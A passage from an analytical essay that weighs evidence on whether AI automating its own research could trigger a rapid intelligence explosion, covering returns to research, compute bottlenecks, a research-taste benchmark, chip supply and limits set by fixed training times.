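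Uplift could rise that far because the models that provide it are improving. If staff reports of an uplift of four in March and about 12 in the autumn were accurate, uplift tripled within eight months, which is almost enough for another doubling. But these are the least reliable numbers in the calculation, and part of any new uplift would go into keeping up with harder problems.

METR's measurement cannot yet show whether Anthropic's progress is still accelerating or sped up only once. It has one slope before October 2025 and another after it, and a year of scores is too short to show whether the second line is bending upwards. Another year should make the difference visible. If progress stays at its new rate, the twelve months to October 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and if the rate doubles again, they will bring roughly four. Evaluators will need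 new benchmarks that are still hard for 2027's models to measure this.

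## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Anthropic's pace will double again only if AI adds to research faster than research gets harder. Step 3 of the strong claim requires this to happen round after round.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months to write the six, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows, even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the first three doublings take two months, one and a half months, and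 just over one month. If this pattern continued, the number of AIs would in theory become infinite after eight months.

In both versions, each doubling takes more papers than the last. The number of AIs writing papers also doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the more general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the one before. So evidence that AI research is getting harder can't refute an explosion unless it also shows how quickly the difficulty rises.

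### The growth model

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can be written as

*growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β*

*A* is software efficiency, or how much ability a company gets from a given amount of compute, and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same things. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows the same team's growth rate by about 30%.

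As long as people do the research, the company has to add more researchers. With these exponents, it must expand its research effort by nearly 80% each time efficiency doubles, or the next doubling will take longer.

Once AI does all the research, the effort grows with the software. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

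*growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying both sides by *A* gives the absolute speed of progress, *dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)*. If *λ* is larger than *β*, growth gets faster as the software improves. If *λ* is smaller, growth slows down, and if the two are equal, it stays exponential. The ratio *λ ÷ β* is the returns to research, which is why the feedback speeds up when the returns are above one.

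In the table below, the first doubling takes three months and *λ* is 0.6.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 3 months | 7.6 months |
| All ten together | 22 months | 30 months | 50 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Even in the explosive case, the first ten take almost two years. The next ten would take 11 months and the ten after that less than six, so a thousandfold gain within six months comes only after nearly three years. To fit the first ten into six months, each doubling would have to take half as long as the one before. That would require *λ* to be one and *β* to be zero, meaning that no researcher duplicates another's work and ideas never get harder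 to find.

The starting pace matters as much as the exponents. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take about seven and a half months in the explosive case and 17 months in the fading one. A fading loop that starts fast can therefore finish ten doublings sooner than an explosive one that starts slowly. Eth and Davidson estimate that the recent doubling time is about six months and guess that full automation might cut it to one or two.

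According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the model also ignores the chips that AI researchers need for experiments, and it assumes that every small gain feeds back immediately, which makes a runaway look easier than it is.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The returns can be estimated before AI does all the research. If progress is steady, they equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson mostly relied on studies by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

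| Field | Central estimate of the returns |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from limited data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of its algorithms doubled about every nine months. The estimate of 1.4 has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even in the best case in the table, the returns may not be above one. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

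Eth and Davidson then used their judgement to adjust the estimate. They thought post-training might double it, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. But compute had been growing during the period they studied, and the extra chips may have helped researchers find better algorithms, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

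That range covers very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and no work is duplicated, as Eth and Davidson assume. With returns of 2, ten doublings take a little over three months. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the ten take 85 years. If some work is duplicated (*λ* = 0.6), the ten doublings take under five months with returns of 2 and ten years with returns of 0.5. The estimate is therefore consistent with an explosion but doesn't make one likely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) says that the whole debate rests on data and assumptions shakier than most people realise.

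Returns above one would also not last forever, because there must be a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above the first AI that can do all of AI research. They argue by analogy that humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, but are presumably not the most intelligent species possible.

Computer chips show that returns can be high even as improvements get harder to make. According to figures that Thorstad used as a warning, research effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or roughly four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled roughly 20 times. That implies about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of research effort, in line with the returns of 5 to 7 that Davidson found for computing hardware, though he and Eth think those figures may be somewhat too high. Progress in chips did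 not run away because chips do not design their successors, so people had to supply the extra effort.

### The strength of the loop today

These estimates apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities, and if the product is above one, progress keeps speeding itself up.

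| Part of the loop | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | How much more efficient software becomes as effort grows | about 1 |
| From ability to research | How much more research gets done when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | largely unknown |
| From software to ability | How much the index rises with software efficiency | about 6.5 |

The returns come out at one because software efficiency, research staff and chips had all roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them. It means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so a thousandfold gain would add about 45 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

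Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about one, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. They assume AI gave little or no uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and spreading the fourfold uplift over the 16 points since then gives 9% per point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration needs. Even this is probably too high, because the staff very likely overestimated the uplift.

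However, 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the staff's later figure of about 12 is also right, the gain per point since March would exceed the 15% threshold unless the models improved by more than seven or eight points in that time.

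In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They see many ways an acceleration could fizzle out but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI may greatly improve only some of the algorithms used in training. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's compute, and AI cuts the compute one of them needs by a factor of 100. The company's overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and improving that process further adds almost nothing. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which looks like the start of an explosion while it lasts.

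### Naam's gap of five to ten times

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and he credits the same model for his chart of the loop's strength. But with the fourfold uplift, that model implies the loop would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger. The result depends mostly on how much AI helps researchers. The table keeps the 16 points, the 6.5 and the returns of one, but uses the lower estimates of uplift from the spring. From the second row on, it also uses Greenblatt's rule for converting a researcher's uplift into faster research when compute stays the same.

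| Estimate of AI's effect | Researcher's uplift | Speed-up of research | Strength of the loop | Times stronger it must become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's figure, counted in full | 4 | 4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| The same figure, with compute unchanged | 4 | 2.1 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.20 | 4.9 |
| Rush's discounts for padding and low-value code | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 9.5 |

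The last two rows cover almost exactly the same range as Naam's. His figure is therefore reasonable for anyone who distrusts the staff survey as much as Kwa and Rush do, but it is much less reliable as a forecast.

One reason is that the returns may be higher than one. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for initial training by a factor of three each year. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year for every stage of training combined. If research effort still tripled each year, the tenfold estimate would put the returns at about 2.1 and halve every gap in the table. In the top row, the loop would already sustain itself. But effort may also have grown faster than threefold, and more effort for the same progress means lower returns. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had risen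 100-fold in six months.

A better reply is that the loop changes as AI takes over more of the work. If AI did all the research, doubling software efficiency would double research effort, so the last two of the three quantities would multiply to one. The strength of the loop would then equal the returns to research, which Eth and Davidson estimate at between 0.5 and 2. Today's loop is weak largely because people and chips still limit how much a better model adds. Naam has good evidence that the feedback was far from explosive in 2026, but we can infer little from it about how strong the feedback would be after full automation.

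Work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas supports Naam's broader argument about diminishing returns. According to Smith, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more, and they concluded from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, as the example of the AI that writes papers shows.

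### Feedback through the economy

Better AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technological one, in which progress in one area of research helps others. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, so the software loop doesn't have to overcome them alone. In a simple simulation with all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years.

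That is very fast for an economy, but it is still years rather than months. It also depends on the generous assumption that the tasks only people can do won't become bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the threshold for fully explosive growth, automating only 13% of tasks, relies on this assumption. With bottlenecks, adding more AI workers helps less and less, and growth trails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

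### Why past data on human researchers may mislead

All these estimates of returns come from decades when people did the research, and AI systems doing research may differ from people in ways that raise or lower the returns.

Several differences suggest that the past figures are too low. A company can use more efficient software to run each AI faster instead of running more copies. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast does not duplicate her own work, so *λ* may be closer to one when researchers become faster than when they become more numerous. As a field grows, it may attract less able people, in which case research effort has grown less than the headcount. In the models, better software counts as more researchers, but a more capable AI might have ideas that no number of today's researchers would have.

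Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, adds that people may have left many easy ideas unused. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since many researchers already knew its main ingredient. Patel thinks AI is especially good at finding such overlooked combinations, because it can keep trying and draw on many neighbouring fields. If so, *β* would be lower for AI than it was for people, at least until those ideas ran out. His best evidence is AI's success with open problems in mathematics, which is encouraging but indirect, since a proof is far easier to check than a new way of training a large model.

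The estimation method can also understate the returns. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort is accurate only while progress is steady. When progress speeds up, efficiency lags behind the increased effort, so the ratio is lower than the true returns. Data from 2026 will have this problem if the acceleration METR found continues.

Other differences suggest that the past figures are too high. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people with different training would. Naam cites OpenAI figures showing 124 times as many tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens measured effort and experiments measured progress, *λ* would be about 0.1, and the feedback would fade at every value of *β* in the first table. Neither assumption is quite right, but those figures don't support a *λ* near one.

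Human researchers also had ever larger computers to work with. Eth and Davidson point out that each new scale may have offered easy ideas that nobody could try before. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If compute stopped growing, new easy ideas might stop appearing, and returns would then be lower than the historical figures suggest. But companies may have found so many improvements for large models because they were building ever larger ones. With a fixed number of chips, they would have good reason to look for improvements that work at the scale they already have.

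## Whether intelligence can make up for a shortage of chips

A company with millions of AIs doing research but a fixed number of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Its research would speed up only as far as better thinking could replace experiments.

Nobody can reliably tell from theory which changes will improve a model, so researchers test a change by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. When chips are scarce, each new experiment takes the place of another. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* therefore argues that an AI researcher is worth running only if its ideas are better than those of the best human. This claim is too strong for companies where AI also writes code and finds bugs. But it explains why a million ordinary AI researchers might add little, while a few with excellent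 research taste could add a lot.

### How much unlimited labour could achieve

Economists often describe two inputs that work together with a formula like this one:

*speed of research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

Compute and labour both start at one and each has a weight of one half, so the speed today is also one. The number *ρ* (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, which can also be expressed as the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*).

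Suppose that *ρ* is −0.2 and compute stays at one. As labour grows without limit, labour^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, so adding researchers can make research at most (½)^(−5), or 32, times as fast. The limit is about 6 times if *ρ* is −0.4, and 2 times if it is −1.

Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, has no such limit. It is a Cobb–Douglas function, so *ρ* is zero and the elasticity is one. Every tenfold increase in labour makes research about 3.5 times as fast, however many researchers there already are.

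| Labour, with compute unchanged | ρ = −1 (elasticity 0.5) | ρ = −0.4 (0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (0.83) | Greenblatt's formula (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 2,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The four columns diverge as labour increases. At Kwa's uplift of 2.5, they all give a speed-up between 1.4 and 1.7, and METR's measurements are not nearly precise enough to tell them apart. So we can infer very little from AI's effect on research in 2026 about what a million times the labour would do.

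The strong claim needs a speed-up near the bottom of the table. To fit ten years of progress into six months, research would have to go 20 times as fast. That takes 232 times the labour in Greenblatt's formula, but more than 100,000 times if *ρ* is −0.2. If *ρ* is −0.4, no amount of labour is enough. The ten years of progress would then take at least 21 months, unless the company got more chips or learned to use them better.

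Most estimates of *ρ* come from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that they range from −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing (a *ρ* of about −0.4). They argued that an explosion on fixed chips would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out of its model and treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, mainly because this is plausible and keeps the calculation simple.

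### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips could easily replace people, companies should have bought many more chips per researcher. If not, they should have kept a similar mix and spent a growing share of their budgets on wages.

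Companies shifted heavily towards chips. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other and that research speed has no upper limit.

They then repeated the estimate, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive because the largest models have grown so much, but companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers could not replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A true elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, more researchers without more large experiments would add nothing.

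So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need compute in general or experiments near the size of the largest models. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their method also assumes that companies buy the cheapest workable mix of people and chips. A company that gets chips through an investment deal, or can't train new staff fast enough, may use a different mix.

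In an online discussion, a reader pointed out that better software lets the same chips run more experiments, as well as more AI researchers. A co-author redid the first estimate with a rough allowance for this, and the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 270 times today's speed. The range within two standard errors runs from a ceiling of just under five times today's speed to no ceiling.

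The elasticity also changes how high the returns to research must be for an explosion on fixed chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | What Whitfill and Wu's model requires for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | Returns to research above one |
| Exactly one | Returns above one after multiplying them by labour's share, so above 2 if labour and compute count equally |
| Below one | Ideas that get easier to find over time, so that even a fixed team of humans would set off an explosion |

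Eth and Davidson's range for the returns, 0.5 to 2, already includes the correction in the middle row, so the returns still only have to exceed one. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the bottom row fairly implausible.

But the bottom row is based on a fixed number of experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow together, so neither has to replace the other. In the same discussion, one author accepted that an explosion would then be possible even with an elasticity below one, provided both kinds of efficiency improved fast enough. This argument fails if useful experiments must keep growing along with the largest models. A company might still avoid the problem for a while by keeping its largest models at the same capability and using the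 efficiency gains to train them with less compute.

### Why the ceiling may be higher than other industries suggest

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing make the shortage of chips look worse than it is. They typically come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also mostly measure short-run effects. Over time, firms reorganise their work to use whatever has become plentiful, and the long-run estimate is close to zero. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks.

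The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee of a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was six times faster. If that is right, better judgement alone would achieve as much as unlimited labour does when *ρ* is −0.4. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the distinction between more workers and better ones is sound, because a laboratory gains much more from brilliant workers than a factory does.

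Better researchers can also get more from each chip. They can test ideas on small models, stop failing experiments early, or find faster ways to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose improvements cut the training time of language models by 1%. A company can combine many small gains like this.

A sceptic can reply that small experiments are a poor guide to large models, so the number of large experiments still limits progress. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even as this number fell. It fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He also argues that reaching superintelligence takes only one route that avoids experiments that need a lot of compute, such as building better tools around an existing model.

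He concludes that *ρ* probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of chips would then matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the effect of a shortage, because in the table above, research with 1,000 times the labour is already about four times slower with *ρ* at −0.2 than in Greenblatt's formula. Better software might multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware, but even Davidson, a leading defender of that possibility, gave it only a 10 to 40% chance in 2025.

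A stronger objection to the low ceilings is that the formula gives absurd results for the past. A reader commenting on the online version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* imagines that today's chips belong to a single researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. Someone in Bob's world could set his speed to one, take *ρ* as −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligences would do research only a few times faster than Bob. But today's companies already do research far more than a few times faster than Bob would. The formula is symmetrical, so someone whose only computing power came from a man with an abacus could also conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

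The reader adds that compute for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while the number of frontier researchers has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If compute and researchers could not replace each other, a shortage of researchers would have stopped progress long ago, and companies would have had little use for more chips.

Davidson found this argument against the simple formula compelling, and it moved him further towards a *ρ* above −0.2. He defended the formula's starting point because companies now pay a great deal for both chips and top researchers, so neither can be the only thing holding them back. He also thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, which has changed much less than total compute.

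The disagreement therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If they do so well, clever researchers can do without most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets, then compare the results. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

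### Direct evidence that AI can use fewer chips

In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of what Davidson had argued from principle by testing how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The model then reads the report and decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so the test separates research taste from programming skill.

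The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile instructions. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits but without AI help in planning experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the benchmark compares the models with the best human attempt.

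Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). When the best human attempt needed 40 hours of chip time, the model typically needed about 17. Each of the model's attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among the best models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

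In the production function, using compute twice as efficiently has the same effect as having twice as much, so it raises the ceiling instead of just bringing research closer to it. If the factor of 2.3 applied to all of a company's experiments, the ceiling with *ρ* at −0.4 would rise from about 6 to 13. In Greenblatt's formula, research would go about 1.5 times as fast even with no extra labour. Another year on the same trend would multiply efficiency by 16, though given the uncertainty in the doubling time, the factor could be anywhere from about 5 to 130.

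The models reach a good result sooner, but their final results have not been improving any faster. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared scores at the end of each attempt, regardless of how much compute it had used. These scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout 2023 to 2026. So most of the recent gain is in using less compute to reach results that an expert could also reach, which saves chips but doesn't necessarily advance research.

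The tasks also suit AI because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and the goal is always clear. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn ran versions in which the scoring method was hidden, as it often is in real research. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who knew how their work would be scored. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Each attempt also had only one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so the benchmark measures time saved on the same hardware. A company that runs thousands of experiments at once might save more time or less.

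Jaffe and Sherburn found no wholly new idea in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The models adjusted known methods, combined them, or modified parts of them. The human experts' submissions contained no new inventions either, so this isn't proof that AI lacks originality. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. The best humans were better than the models at recognising when an improvement was due to luck. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

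In one part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking can replace experiments by making Opus 5.0 think much more between them. It then used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently and cost 53% more, but the uncertainty range includes no gain. The extra thinking also runs on chips, so some of the compute a company saved on experiments would go to running its AI researchers.

An AI that could predict the result of an experiment wouldn't need to run it. When models had to predict scores on four of the tasks, the best ones closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, they wouldn't close 90% of it until October 2030. This suggests that AI will get better at choosing experiments well before it can do without them.

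Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated how their trend would change existing forecasts if it held for frontier research. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's assumptions, improving research taste alone leads to an intelligence explosion in 88% of simulations, up from 51%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range, but only if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive because they assume that choosing which problems matter, the part of research taste the two did not measure, improves just as fast.

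### How quickly companies can get more chips

Making more chips would also ease the shortage, but the supply grows slowly compared with the changes the strong claim requires. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold. At the newer rate, capacity grows by about 60% in six months. In Greenblatt's formula, 60% more research compute makes research about 24% faster.

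The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in the same year. If companies use that capacity for research, they will have more and more AI researchers for each chip available for experiments, and the ceiling will matter more.

A leading company's compute can grow faster than the world's total supply if the company takes a larger share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If they somehow took all the rest, they would have three to five times as much. Five times the compute would make research about twice as fast under Greenblatt's formula, and the companies could make this gain only once.

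Money is another limit. Epoch AI also reports that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled to 1.4% of the country's economic output in the first quarter of 2026. Three more doublings would bring it to about 11%. Local opposition is slowing construction too. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They put the value of projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion.

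New chips also need memory, a building and electricity, and can't be used until all three are ready. Chip factories take years to build, so a much larger supply in 2027 would have to come mainly from factories that already exist or are well under construction.

### Whether AI can speed up the supply

AI might help design better chips and eventually build the factories that make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as two feedback loops that could add to the one in software. The table gives the main delay in each loop and the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation if regulation and conflict did not interfere.

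| Loops at work | What AI adds | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Better algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Software and chip technology | Better chips from existing factories | Many months to produce enough of the new chips | About 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Robots that build and run more factories | Years to build a factory | About 90% |

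Further down the table, the chances are higher but the delays are longer. These are judgements from March 2025. The reasoning is that progress in chips has been unusually responsive to research effort, as the figures since 1971 show, and that if robots could build every part of a factory, including more robots, twice as many robots could build twice as much.

Better chip designs help slowly because they improve only new chips. Factories can begin to make a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. If an AI invented a chip twice as good as today's and every factory switched to it immediately, the world's total computing power after six months would be only about 30% higher than with the old design. A company could get more out of the new chips by reserving them for its largest training runs, but other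 customers would want them too.

Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to automate chip design later than software. Specialists outside the AI companies teach much of what they know to apprentices in person, which leaves little data for training models. Engineers must also test new designs and manufacturing methods in the physical world. Automated factories would come last, because they need capable robots throughout the supply chain, from mining to assembly.

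AI may shorten all these delays, for example by finding quicker ways to build a factory, but it would have to start with the factories and machines that already exist. The hardware loops therefore make long-run acceleration more likely, but do little to raise the chance of an explosion within months. If a chip shortage slowed software progress, better chips and more factories could speed it up again years later. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could increase effective compute about ten trillion-fold before reaching physical limits, and better chip technology about another million-fold.

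## Steps that take a fixed time

Even with plenty of chips, a company has to wait for steps that must happen one after another. In a training run, each adjustment to the model's numbers starts from the result of the one before. Nobody can test the finished model, or use it to help build its successor, until the run ends. Adding workers, human or artificial, doesn't shorten this wait.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists such steps among the frictions that could hold back an explosion. Chan, Winter and their co-authors, who include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, take an explosion seriously. They conclude that there is no direct evidence of how much these slow steps would matter. Most work on the question is theoretical.

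### Ord's condition for growth without limit

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the fact that AI improves in rounds. He compares this to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which are short enough to sound smooth. In AI development a step may last months, and the continuous growth model that economists use leaves out this delay.

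Let *T₁*, *T₂* and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and *ΔA₁*, *ΔA₂* and so on the ability that each round adds. Ord proves that ability grows past every limit by some finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

*T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite*

*ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite*

For ability to pass every level before a given date, infinitely many rounds of improvement must fit in before that date, and their gains must add up without limit. If only finitely many rounds fit, and each adds a finite amount, the total on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, ability never rises by more than that sum. If both conditions hold, ability passes every level before that date.

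If rounds of improvement can't get shorter than some minimum, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain from each round. The same is true if the rounds shrink too slowly, for example if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on.

Two of Ord's examples show that whether ability becomes infinite in a finite time depends little on the size of the gains. Suppose that in both, ability starts at 1 and the first round takes a year. In the first example, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A*. After 25 months ability is a 620-digit number, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to ability. Ability grows just 70-fold in the first 50 years, then becomes infinite after about a century.

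The theorem therefore settles whether growth can reach infinity, but not how fast it can be. The strong claim requires only very fast growth. The theorem still matters because many models of an explosion get their most dramatic dates from the final approach to infinity, when each doubling takes days and then hours. A minimum length for each round rules out that stage.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum

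In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple intelligence explosion, which Ord uses as an illustration. In his example, AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of speed makes the researchers think twice as fast, which halves the wait for the next doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, as in Yudkowsky's later version, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

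If every round takes at least three months, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years in total. After that, each doubling takes three months, so speed grows 16-fold a year. The table also shows results for a one-month minimum.

| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Minimum of three months | Minimum of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
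| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | | 512 | 262,144 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | about 1 billion |

The three columns are indistinguishable until year 3.75. After that, growth depends almost entirely on the minimum. Software efficiency has been rising about threefold a year. If the numbers represented software efficiency, 16-fold growth a year would be only about two and a half times today's pace, and a one-month minimum would raise that to more than seven times.

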